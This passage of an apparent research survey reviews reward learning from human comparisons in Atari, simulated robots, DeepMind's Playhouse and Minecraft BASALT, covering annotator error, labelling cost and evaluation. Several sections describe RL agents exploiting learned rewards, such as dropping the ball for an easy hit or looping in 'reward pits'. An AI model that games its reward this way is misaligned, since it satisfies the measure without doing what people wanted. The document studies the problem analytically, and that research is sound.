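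T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices, again ranked by score. It reached 6,869 in Q\*bert, where the best recording scored 875, and clearly beat the novices in Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Both, like Hero, are maze games with several competing objectives. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that stretches from different parts of a long task are hard to compare, such as one where the player fetches a key and one where the player dodges a skull. A person might hesitate over such a pair, but T-REX labels it by which whole game scored higher.

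On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being ranked in the wrong order. With crowd workers' rankings, it beat the best recording in five of the eight Atari games. On most of the robot tasks, it also worked without a ranking, by assuming that an agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

These successes come with no general guarantee. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a finite set of ranked recordings for which every reward that minimizes T-REX's loss leads to a badly suboptimal policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the more practical objection that the reward stays fixed while the agent reaches situations the recordings never covered.

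### Newer test beds

Many recent experiments use simulated robots instead of Atari. *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, tests its reward model on six walking and running datasets, two mazes and five robot-arm tasks. The closest counterpart to the Atari studies in a newer game is Jelley and colleagues' work on Bleeding Edge, which also used the screen as input and a program as the annotator.

Researchers mainly at Electronic Arts used T-REX itself in *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) to add rewards to recorded play. An agent then learns from the recordings without any further practice. The researchers argue that studios have plenty of player data but often no reward function. They tested this in a 3D city game where the agent has to follow a complicated route to a goal, and again used the true reward to produce the rankings.

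The agent scored 34.5 with the learned reward and 34.4 with the true one, but an agent given the same constant reward at every step scored 33.1, and plain imitation scored 33.8. Almost any sensible use of these recordings produced a good player, so the game is a weak test of the reward model. The robot datasets in the same study show larger differences between the methods. On one walking dataset, the scores were 25.7 with a constant reward, 52.7 with the learned reward and 78.1 with the true one. On several others, the learned reward scored higher than the true one, but the main results show the best of four amounts of ranked data for each dataset, which favors the learned reward.

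## What changes when people do the comparing

The contractors who labelled Atari clips for Christiano and colleagues did not need to know the games or the learning algorithm. Short clips often fail to show what a game is about, so the researchers told them to play each game for five minutes first. They then compared clips in pairs and picked the one in which "better things happen".

The instructions explained in a line or two for each game what counted as better. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. In Q\*bert, changing the colour of blocks was good, while jumping off the side or running into an enemy was very bad. Contractors were to treat a clip as average play if the player had died before it began, but as "definitely bad" if it might include even one frame of the death. They were to choose "can't tell" only if they were truly confused.

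A simulated annotator adds up points, but a contractor had to decide how many coloured blocks make up for one fall. The rule that only visible events count pushed people towards judging as the simulated annotator does. However, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that people rarely ignore where a clip starts, where it ends or how lucky the player was.

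Better preparation can make people follow a rule more closely. Yuan and colleagues asked their crowd workers to play each Atari game for at least ten minutes, and for every task they supplied five examples that an expert had judged and explained. They tested the value of such help on clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. Workers who had only the written description agreed least with expert labels. The worked examples raised agreement, and discarding the work of people who did badly on clips with known answers raised it further, to 98%. However, the instructions told workers to judge first by whether the car reached the finish, then by whether it avoided a crash, then by speed. The result shows that people can apply a ranked checklist reliably, which is easier than agreeing on what good driving looks like.

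People do not always play the game before giving feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024), they watched an example video instead of playing a practice game, then corrected the agent's moves in clips of Pong.

### Time and cost

The human-labelled runs of Christiano and colleagues took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost $36, or less than a cent each, but this excludes the time people spent learning the game and waiting for new clips, and the work of organising them.

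Human labels also arrive less regularly than simulated ones. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the simulated annotator answered after every round of 100,000 agent steps, but people labelled a batch only about every six hours, or once in twelve rounds, so an agent could practise for more than a million steps before anyone judged its latest behaviour. At that rate, a full run of 500 rounds would last about ten days and include only nine hours of labelling. In the 2017 experiments, contractors worked at uneven rates, so a large share of the labels could come from one narrow phase of training. Both problems could make human labels less useful even if every judgement were right.

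Longer behaviour takes much longer to judge. In *ARM* (2026), a study of object-handling robots, annotators marked whether the robot was progressing, regressing or doing neither. They completed 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, about one every two minutes. When they had to mark exactly where each stage of the task began and ended, they completed only 100. The next section covers marking events in whole episodes of a 3D game, which is closer to this kind of work than to choosing between two Atari clips.

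The best clip length also depends on the task. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated single clips of simulated robots. Clips of 50 steps were too short for judging a hopping robot, so the experimenters allowed up to 200 steps. They avoided much longer clips because these tend to be harder for reward learning methods. A session took about an hour, including paperwork, and covered 274 clips, or roughly 13 seconds per rating.

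### Human labels against simulated ones

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on 5,500 human labels for each of seven Atari games. In most games, the agent did about as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated labels. It often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated labels. The researchers suggest that human labels may have been less effective because of mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling.

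Two games stood out. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did much better than the one trained on simulated labels, and even outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score. People tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent useful guidance long before it could overtake.

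On simulated robots, with 700 labels per task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where human labels were clearly better. The instructions told people to prioritize standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful step towards walking. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

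*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* again compared human labels with simulated ones, this time on nine games and with agents that had first imitated an expert. Human labels did better only in BeamRider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in the other five games, including Q\*bert and Enduro. Human labels therefore don't always fail in Q\*bert or have an advantage in Enduro, as they did in 2017. With demonstrations, the Q\*bert agent no longer had to learn everything from confusing clips. In Enduro, the newer learning algorithm could learn to pass cars without human encouragement.

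Each combination of game and label budget had only one human-labelled run, so small differences in score between human and simulated labels mean little. Runs with identical settings can end with quite different scores, especially in Breakout, where the score depends heavily on whether the agent discovers tunnelling.

### Mistakes

People mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs in the 2018 experiments, a rate that, in simulated labels, did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

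A likely reason is that points are rare. If 9% of pairs have a winner, the other 91% are ties. An annotator who mislabels one pair in ten, ties included, will then mark about 9% of all pairs as preferences when they are really ties. That is about as many pairs as have a real winner, so at least half of the labels that favour one clip carry no information about the score. In a game where nearly every pair has a winner, at most about a tenth of the same annotator's preference labels would be wrong.

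The appendix that reports the 5% to 10% rate doesn't explain how the experimenters counted mistakes. If they compared the labels with the game's score, some of the "mistakes" were probably deliberate choices. For example, someone might reject a clip because the player dies in it, even if the game takes away no points for dying.

### Labels meant to teach

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent became passive, presumably because the annotator wanted to teach it to survive. Reaching anything of value in this game means risking death many times, and the easiest way to avoid dying is to do very little.

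In Pong and Breakout, annotators gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring. This is understandable, since few 1.7-second clips contain a point, and in the rest, hitting the ball is the most visible sign of competence. However, the learned reward sometimes made it worth dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

The instructions may have contributed. The 2017 guide to Breakout mentions hitting the ball first and breaking blocks second, and the 2018 contractors worked from similar instructions. Yuan and colleagues instead told crowd workers to prefer the clip that scored more, and their human labels far outperformed simulated ones in Breakout. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the wording, but the effect of the wording would be easy to test.

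Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference produced what *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* calls "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating a fruitless action because the reward model scored it highly. Researchers might instead have expected the preference to help in games where points are rare.

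Rewarding steps towards a goal is called reward shaping, and it was also the reason for the success in Enduro. It seems to fail when the agent can collect the reward for a step without going on to the goal. A car that keeps gaining on the one ahead will pass it, but a paddle can keep hitting the ball without winning a point, and an explorer can walk towards the same door repeatedly.

People who know they are training a system may deliberately shape its rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which annotators changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. In the paper's own experiments, changing only the question people answered shifted their preferences towards an intended way of judging, though the effect was significant only for some combinations of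 question and setting.

### Error or a different goal

Simulated mistakes did little harm in Breakout and Pong, so random errors can't easily explain why human labels did so much worse there. The annotators' emphasis on ball contact is the better explanation. In Montezuma's Revenge, both causes contributed, but the experiments don't show how much each mattered.

Pong does not fully fit this account. Doubling the number of human labels substantially improved the agent, whereas very few simulated labels were enough to master the game. If annotators simply wanted something other than points, more of their labels should not have raised the score. The larger set may have contained enough clips of points being scored for the reward model to learn that points matter too, but with only one run for each number of labels, the improvement could also be luck.

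Collecting more labels, or asking several people about the same pair, will average out random mistakes but will not correct a shared preference for ball contact, and may only reinforce it in the reward model. Correcting it requires different instructions, longer clips or new labels on the behaviour that the agent learns to exploit.

A difference from the built-in score is a fault only if the score measures what people want. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total true reward displayed above it to help with close calls. Most still chose the lower-scoring clip when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. Yuan and colleagues wrote such a preference into their instructions, which rank a robot that walks normally above one that is slipping or about to fall, even if the second has travelled further. An agent that follows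 these labels may score fewer points and still be closer to what its users asked for.

### Goals that no score describes

Christiano and colleagues also trained a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, a behaviour that, like the backflips and keeping level with traffic in Enduro, has no built-in score. This took 800 comparisons and under an hour of human time. The Enduro agent needed only four million frames of play, compared with 50 million steps in an ordinary run.

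The researchers labelled the comparisons for all three behaviours themselves. They knew how the algorithm worked and had a precise idea of what they wanted, so contractors might have needed to make more comparisons. The evidence of success is mainly video. This is convincing for a backflip, which a robot either does or doesn't do, but less convincing for behaviour that is a matter of degree, such as staying level with other cars.

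Yuan and colleagues show how an independent check might work. They trained a walking robot that could be set to move more or less like a human, then showed five people clips made at three settings without saying which was which. All five identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least human-like. The test is tiny, but it measures the intended quality directly, using judges who had no stake in the result.

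### Getting more from each judgement

People can save labelling time by judging many situations at once. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, displayed 2,000 still images of a simulated robot as dots on a map, with similar images close together. The user hovers over dots to see the images, draws loops around a few clusters and ranks them. Every image in a higher-ranked cluster then counts as preferred to every image in a lower-ranked one. Ranking five clusters of 20 images, for example, produces 4,000 comparisons.

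With simulated users, a robot arm matched the best result of ordinary comparisons after 1,330 seconds of estimated human time instead of 3,345, and a robot that had to stand on its head did so after 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489. This cut the time by factors of about 2.5 and 7. The baseline labels contained no errors, which favoured ordinary comparisons. But the baseline also used single images at three seconds per comparison, which put ordinary comparisons at a disadvantage, because contractors had compared video clips at that speed and the robots of Christiano and colleagues had learned much less from single frames than from clips. Checks with a real user covered only two tasks. Still images also can't convey goals that depend on movement, such as a backflip.

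In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to groups of videos and tested it on ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work. Each spent 21 minutes judging a hopping robot with the new interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. The new interface yielded 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of its preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The robot also scored higher on average with the new interface, 1,043 against 648, but this difference was not statistically significant. Several participants found the new interface harder to use or more mentally demanding.

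Part of the gain in preferences comes from how the software counts them. When a user prefers one group of eight clips to another, the software records eight preferences from a single decision. It could record all 64 possible pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did, but in trials this often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour. In a simulation that gave each method the same number of preferences, robots learned less from groups chosen by an algorithm than from ordinary pairs. Letting the simulated user choose the groups removed this disadvantage, which suggests that the overview of all the clips is at least as valuable as the extra preferences. Kompatscher and colleagues used the interface themselves to teach the hopping robot a double backflip, giving 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes.

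Having a computer choose the pairs may also work better with human labels than the Atari experiments suggest. Yuan and colleagues collected 100 crowd labels for each of two robot tasks, either on random pairs or on pairs where several reward models disagreed. Using the pairs where models disagreed raised the average score from 47 to 64 in a maze and from 43 to 63 on a hopping robot. Each average covers only three runs, but both improvements are larger than the spread between runs.

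### How far annotators agree

Neither Atari study reports how often two people agreed on the same pair, so the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on their labels is unknown. The closest recent figures on agreement come from studies of AI-generated video.

For *UVE* (2025), researchers compared videos generated from the same text prompt, and three other people then relabelled a sample of the pairs. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.803, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With two equally common answers, this would mean that two people agree on about 90% of pairs, as expected if each independently misjudged about 5%. But the researchers had kept only pairs they could judge with confidence, and unselected clips from a game would include many closer calls.

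In *WorldMark* (2026), forty annotators compared videos from interactive world models on ten qualities, such as how well the picture followed a command to turn. They called 11.2% of pairs a tie. Their other judgments matched an automatic measure 85.1% of the time, and the averages for individual annotators ranged only from 81.3% to 88.7%. How often the annotators agreed with each other can't be calculated, because the study kept only totals for each annotator, and two people who each match the measure on 85% of the same pairs may agree with each other on anything from 70% to 100% of them. Qualities with more ties tended to have lower agreement with the measure (a correlation of −0.76), so people probably disagree with it most often when the two videos are hard to tell apart.

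## Human judgements of long play in 3D games

Two Atari clips are easy to compare because they come from the same game and last under two seconds. Longer play in a 3D world may have neither advantage. One such world is the Playhouse, a simulated house in which DeepMind studies agents that respond to ordinary language. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes a house with several rooms, containing furniture and movable objects of various shapes, sizes and colours. A person called the setter gives instructions and asks questions. A solver, either another person or an agent, carries out the instructions and answers the questions.

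Suppose that in one five-minute episode the setter asks for a tower of tissue rolls and then for the number of bananas in the pantry, and the solver builds the tower but miscounts the bananas. In another episode the setter asks for a toy train engine on top of the wardrobe, and the solver finds the engine but can't get it up there. To judge which solver did better, an annotator would have to weigh the miscount against the failure to place the engine, and allow for the tasks' difference in difficulty. Starting both episodes in the same house with the same instruction would help only at first, because the setter reacts to what the solver does and the conversations soon diverge.

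Annotators could instead judge each episode on its own. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an earlier Playhouse study, they marked episodes as successful or unsuccessful, and 87.56% of their verdicts on human solvers matched the majority verdict. Always answering "successful" would probably have done about as well, because annotators judged more than 90% of human performances successful. When an agent practises for minutes at a time, a single verdict also doesn't identify which of its actions helped.

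### Comparing an episode with itself

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used another method in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Annotators watch a recording from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue, and click on moments when the solver gets closer to or further from the current goal. If the instruction is to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they mark picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as positive. They mark picking up something else, wandering into the wrong room or knocking objects over as negative. They also mark everything the solver says, and a sensible question, such as which of two balls the setter means, counts as positive.

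Each mark becomes a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. A positive mark means that the annotator prefers the situation after it to the situation before it, and a negative mark means the opposite. The team calls this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. The reward model gives each moment a utility $U$, a single number based on everything the solver has seen and heard since the episode began. For an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later moment $t_2$, the loss is

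$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1}) & \text{if all marks in between are positive,} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_{t_1}-U_{t_2}) & \text{if all marks in between are negative,} \\ C\,(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between,} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $C$ is a constant that the experimenter chooses. The method ignores pairs with both kinds of mark in between.

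Suppose a solver picks up a tissue roll, which earns a positive mark, and later drops it, which earns a negative one. Two moments before the pick-up, two while the solver holds the roll, and two after the drop form 15 pairs. Four pairs have only the pick-up between their two moments, four have only the drop, and three have no mark. The method ignores the remaining four because they have both marks in between. The reward model therefore learns that holding the roll is better than not having picked it up or having dropped it. The marks don't show whether the solver is better off after the drop than at the start, although dropping the roll beside the bathtub it was meant for may well be progress.

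The loss for unmarked stretches appears only in the paper's appendix, but it probably matters a lot. Without it, utility could rise gradually for a minute before the pick-up and still satisfy every comparison. The loss pushes the change towards the moment the annotator marked.

One click can produce many comparisons this way, but they all repeat the same judgement, so the click provides little more information than an ordinary label. The main gain is that both sides of every comparison share the same house, the same conversation and usually the same instruction. Annotators also choose which moments to judge, whereas in the Atari studies software chose the clips.

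The drawback is that utilities from different episodes are hard to compare. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that scores learned with the Bradley-Terry model are meaningful only for ranking items like those compared in training. The Playhouse model is never trained on comparisons between episodes, so if one episode ends with a utility of 5 and another with 3, the solver in the first did not necessarily do better.

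### Paying for changes in utility

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t).$$

Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. The arbitrary zero point cancels out, and the agent gets no reward just for letting time pass. The formula also partly protects against the loops that trapped Atari agents. If an agent picks up an object and puts it down again, it loses the reward it gained, as long as utility returns to its old level. The network could still assign a higher utility after each repetition, because it takes the whole history into account.

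Discounting weakens this protection. The Playhouse agents used a discount factor of 0.96, so a gain of 1 followed ten steps later by a loss of 1 is worth $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 0.34, instead of 0. The usual fix is to discount the later utility in the reward too, which gives $\gamma U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to train robot arms. There is no sign in the Playhouse results that the simpler version did harm.

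### A reward model built like the agent

The reward model has the same architecture as the agent it trains. A deep convolutional network processes each image, and a transformer combines its output with the words of the dialogue. A recurrent network then carries a running summary through the episode. The model needs this memory because the same view of a duck on a shelf can mean success or failure, depending on an instruction given a minute earlier. A small final network turns the summary into a utility. The standard agent has 71 million weights, about 1,100 times as many as the Atari reward network.

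Such a large network could easily overfit the marks, so training starts from an agent that has already learned to imitate human solvers. Two auxiliary tasks that need no marks then keep the network from specialising too narrowly. It has to predict what a human solver will do next and tell whether an image and a piece of text come from the same episode. The loss on each task has the same weight as the loss on the marks.

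The team also created examples of failure. For each episode, with a probability of about one third, the training program replaced either the setter's instruction or something the solver had said with its equivalent from another episode. A solver who is asked to count bananas but puts a duck on a shelf has failed, however skilfully it was done. Without such examples, the reward model might have learned to reward picking things up whatever the instruction. A few of the examples will be wrongly labelled as failures, because a "yes" taken from one conversation can be the right answer in another.

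In a variant, the network predicted at each time step whether an annotator would give a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and the agent received the predicted marks as its reward. This agent did better than one that only imitated people, but significantly worse than one trained on changes in utility. One possible reason is that a click made a second late doesn't change the comparison between the start and end of that minute, but it trains a network that predicts individual marks to predict one at the wrong moment.

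### What five million marks achieved

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The total is 750 times the largest number of labels in an Atari run. If all the episodes lasted five minutes, they contain about 30,000 hours of play. Some episodes show two people, and others show a person instructing an agent. In a third group, a second person watched the agent and took over when it failed, so the recording contains both the mistake and its correction. On average, 1.2 annotators marked each episode, and the team did not report how often the annotators agreed.

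Practising with live human setters would have been far too slow, so the team restored the house from a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter can't answer a question or react to a mistake, which limits what the agent can learn about conversation. The agent also kept imitating human solvers during this training.

Success roughly doubled on the Position test, in which the agent must put one named object next to another. Further imitation alone had stopped helping after about 700,000 updates. The agent never received rewards from the program that checks this test. It also improved on the other five scripted tests, which cover skills such as lifting and counting, and it beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many weights.

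The team also trained an agent on the exact rewards from these six tests. It did well on the tests but badly when people judged it on 162 varied and deliberately difficult requests, where the agent trained on the learned reward did much better. In Atari, the true score is the standard for a learned reward, but in the Playhouse an exact reward for a few narrow tasks was worse than an approximate reward for everything people might ask.

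In live sessions with human setters, the agent succeeded in 89% of interactions and finished sooner than the agent trained by imitation alone. This is 93% of the human level according to the paper's text and 92% according to two other passages, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent improved more at moving objects than at answering questions.

### Accuracy and the amount of data

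None of these results shows how accurately the reward model predicts human marks. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports no held-out accuracy, overall or for different amounts of data. In its examples from recordings kept out of training, the reward rises when the solver picks up a yellow fruit, as instructed, and falls when it grabs a red one. When the experimenters replaced the solver's correct answers with wrong ones, the reward turned negative, more so for nonsense than for plausible mistakes. These checks are sensible, but a few chosen examples don't establish how often the model is wrong.

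The learned reward model gave the agent similar rewards on practice episodes and new ones. This is evidence that the agent had not memorised the practice episodes, but it does not test whether the rewards were right.

A project on building towers comes closest to an experiment on the amount of data. The team collected and marked 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, fitted a reward model and trained a better agent. It then collected 66,000 more with the improved agent and repeated the process. The second agent outscored people on a set of tower-building requests. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of having more marks, marking more competent play and training further. The team leaves the question of how performance depends on the amount of data to later research.

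We therefore cannot tell whether five million marks were necessary. The Playhouse agent had to handle almost any request about the objects in a house, so it would be unsurprising if it needed more labels than the Pong agent. The evidence on model size is somewhat better. Performance rose steadily from 5 million to 165 million weights, but the team enlarged the reward model and the agent together, so the gain may come from either.

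*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) tests whether networks can tell if the solver completed the task in held-out recordings from a simulated household. It does not test them on partial progress, which is harder to judge.

*Event2Reward* offers the most direct evidence that judgements within an attempt are more useful than comparisons between attempts, though it studied robot arms, not games. Nie and colleagues started with a model that had learned to predict progress from the time elapsed in successful attempts. They then added further recordings, with either preferences between whole attempts or comparisons within an attempt, such as that a robot has made less progress after dropping a cup than just before. Robots trained with the within-attempt comparisons averaged 36.7% on a measure of success over the whole of training, compared with 19.4% for preferences between attempts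 and 19.6% for elapsed time alone. A likely explanation is that a failed attempt can contain real progress and a successful one can contain setbacks, so a judgement of the whole attempt gives little information about either.

The within-attempt comparisons did not work without the elapsed-time labels, because the model's predictions within an attempt then varied by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to guide a robot. The logistic loss used in the Playhouse is less prone to this problem because it keeps pushing utilities apart even after they are in the right order.

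Marks also have a weakness that collecting more of them would not fix. People tend to mark what they can see happening, and the method treats every mark as equally important. Suppose a chair blocks the way to the shelf. An annotator may mark moving the chair as irrelevant to the instruction, and an agent that learns from many such marks may hesitate to move chairs even when that is the only way to reach the shelf. The Interactive Agents Team suggests judging longer stretches as a remedy, but this would give the agent fewer signals to learn from.

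### Minecraft tasks that have no score

Whole videos are easier to compare if every player has the same task and starts in the same place, as in the BASALT competitions. These are set in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up and place blocks in a large open world. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes four tasks: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build a pen and shut a pair of farm animals in it, and build a house in the style of the surrounding village. After making the waterfall, the agent must also take a picture of it by ending the episode while facing it.

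None of the tasks has a score. A program could check whether water is flowing, but not whether the waterfall is beautiful or the house matches its neighbours. The organisers supplied a written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, and teams could train their agents however they liked.

To rank the entries, the organisers picked two agents, a task and a starting world for each match, and showed the two resulting videos to a contractor, who decided which agent had done the task better. The TrueSkill rating system turned the results into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every match. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two agents' skills determines the chance of winning. TrueSkill scores agents rather than individual videos, so it can't rate a new agent until people have compared it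 with others.

It took thousands of comparisons to get a stable ranking. The table shows the scores for the top three teams and the organisers' baseline, which only imitated the recordings. The organisers rescaled the scores on each task so that the average entry gets zero.

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Make a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
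| Build an animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Build a village house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its results on the waterfall task and was about average on the other tasks. Shah and colleagues think repeating the evaluation might well have changed the order of the top three. No team did much better than the others on the house-building task, because none made much progress on it. The scores are relative to the agents in that year's contest, so they can't be used to tell whether entries improved from one year to the next.

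The organisers hoped to encourage learning from human feedback, and offered to retrain the best entries with up to ten hours of it. None of the top three teams accepted. KAIROS combined a hand-written program with networks that recognised scenery and imitated human movement, and obsidian used only imitation.

### A reward model that stayed out of the contest

NotYourRL, which finished third, came closest to the method of the Atari studies. The team first trained its agent to imitate the recordings, then planned to improve it with a reward model trained on comparisons. The team ran short of time and replaced human judgements with fixed rules. These rules ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones from the same episode.

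The reward model predicted the preferred clip with more than 80% accuracy on all four tasks. But training the agent on the model's scores did not visibly improve its behaviour, so the team submitted the agent trained only by imitation.

An accuracy of 80 per cent would be respectable on human labels, but a network could get most of these labels right without learning what makes a good waterfall. It need only recognise purposeful movement to predict that a human clip beats a random one, and it can use signs of elapsed time, such as a half-built fence, to tell late clips from early ones. The team similarly suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. They expected real human judgements to work better, but nobody tested this in the competition.

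### What BEDD contains

The next year's competition produced a public dataset that would allow such a test. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with every key press and mouse movement, and 3,049 human comparisons of pairs of videos.

| Task | Videos of people | Hours | Average episode | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 s | 722 |
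| Make a waterfall | 4,230 | 97 | 84 s | 682 |
| Build an animal pen | 2,833 | 89 | 119 s | 914 |
| Build a village house | 1,399 | 85 | 391 s | 731 |

The dataset labels 95% of the human attempts as successes, but this only means that the player ended the episode deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, regardless of how good the house was.

The comparisons cover 17 players: the top 13 teams of 2022, an imitation baseline, an agent acting at random, and two of the researchers. Sixty-five crowd workers spent 273 hours on them, or more than five minutes per pair, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips. But these workers did more than choose the better player or declare a draw. They also answered several questions about each pair, such as which player seemed more human and which had found a cave, and explained their choice in writing, in an average of 37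 words. The dataset has 27,905 separate judgements in total.

The extra questions reveal differences that one overall choice would hide. GoUp, the best agent, used hand-written plans and image recognition. It made waterfalls about as reliably as people did, but judges rated it much lower on where it put them and the pictures it took. The overall scores were 2.43 and 2.17 for the two researchers, 0.73 for GoUp, −0.32 for the imitation baseline and −1.35 for the random agent.

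Milani and colleagues hope that others will use the judgements to automate evaluation, so that a new agent doesn't need hundreds of hours of human viewing. A reward model is an obvious candidate, but it would have less data to learn from than the number of comparisons suggests. The benchmark lists eleven test worlds per task. If each player appears once in each world, there are only 748 different videos, and each is used in about eight comparisons. A random split of the comparisons would put the same videos in training and test. Even with a split by video, a network could learn to recognise GoUp's or the researchers' style of play and predict the winner from that. A fair test would hold out entire players, but with 17 players there would be few to test on.

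### Preferences taken from demonstrations

Others have tried to get preferences from recordings of people playing instead. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) extends NotYourRL's idea by pairing a clip from a human demonstration with a clip of the agent's own play. It always labels the demonstration as better, so no one has to watch the clips, and it fits a reward model to these labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

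The agent also learns from the human demonstrations alongside its own experience, so it has examples of competent play from the start. The demonstrations also provide images for training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can reconstruct the image from them. About 90% of the training images came from the BASALT cave videos. The policy and the reward model both take the compressed images as input.

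The researchers tested DIP-RL on tree-chopping instead of a BASALT task. Tree-chopping has a built-in score of one point per log, which they did not give DIP-RL. The agent always started in the same spot, could collect at most four logs, and had 25 human demonstrations to learn from. The researchers removed most of the game's controls, which cut the number of button combinations from 8,641 to 24.

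During 800,000 steps of practice, DIP-RL collected all four logs in at least one episode, which matches the human players. This measure is lenient because one lucky episode is enough. On average, DIP-RL collected about two and a half times as many logs as an agent that learned from the true score without demonstrations. But a simpler method, SQIL, collected 13.8% more than DIP-RL. SQIL gives every step of a human recording a reward of 1 and every step of the agent's own play a reward of 0. Both methods used the same autoencoder and learning algorithm, so fitting a reward model to the inferred preferences seems to have brought no benefit on average.

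Novoseller and colleagues suggest that training may have been unstable because their reward kept changing as the agent learned. They also see a potential advantage in a learned reward, which can give the agent credit for playing well, while SQIL never does. However, the labels undermine this advantage by ranking the agent's clips lower even when it chops trees as well as a person. Human comparisons would avoid this problem and could also favor a beautiful waterfall over an adequate one when both come from demonstrations.

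### Recent uses of the Minecraft data

Since 2025, researchers have used BASALT mainly as a source of demonstrations and as a template for evaluation. *PLAICraft* (2025), which introduces a Minecraft dataset with synchronised video, speech and actions, cites the competition and BEDD as examples of human evaluation on open-ended tasks. Apparently nobody has published a reward model trained on BEDD's 3,049 comparisons.

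The strongest recent agent trained on the demonstrations uses no reward model. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Mirror, which first learns to generate video of what a skilled player would see next. They trained this video model on almost 3,000 hours of Minecraft play and then on the BASALT recordings for each task. A second network learns from the agent's own attempts which keys and mouse movements would make the next frames look like the generated ones. Five hours of play in the game were enough to train it.

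Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts and completed the waterfall task in 36%, compared with 95% and 100% for people. When the second network could also learn from recorded human key presses, the figures rose to 91% and 45%. All the agents' percentages in the comparison are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that each agent made one attempt in each of the eleven test worlds. If so, the rise from 36% to 45% on the waterfall task is a difference of one attempt, from four successes to five.

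Mirror and every other learned agent in the comparison scored zero on the animal pen and the village house, while GoUp's pre-programmed actions produced a house in 91% of attempts. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), a group of agents built on a general model finished the game, so these zeros are not a limit on what AI can do in Minecraft.

Ryu and colleagues measured success by whether the agent completed the task, and did not ask people to compare the videos. GoUp and Mirror each completed the waterfall task in 36% of attempts, even though BEDD's judges had been unimpressed by GoUp's choice of location and its pictures. Judging whether Mirror's waterfalls are more beautiful than GoUp's would require human judges, or a reward model trained on their choices.

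## Predicting what players and viewers say they felt

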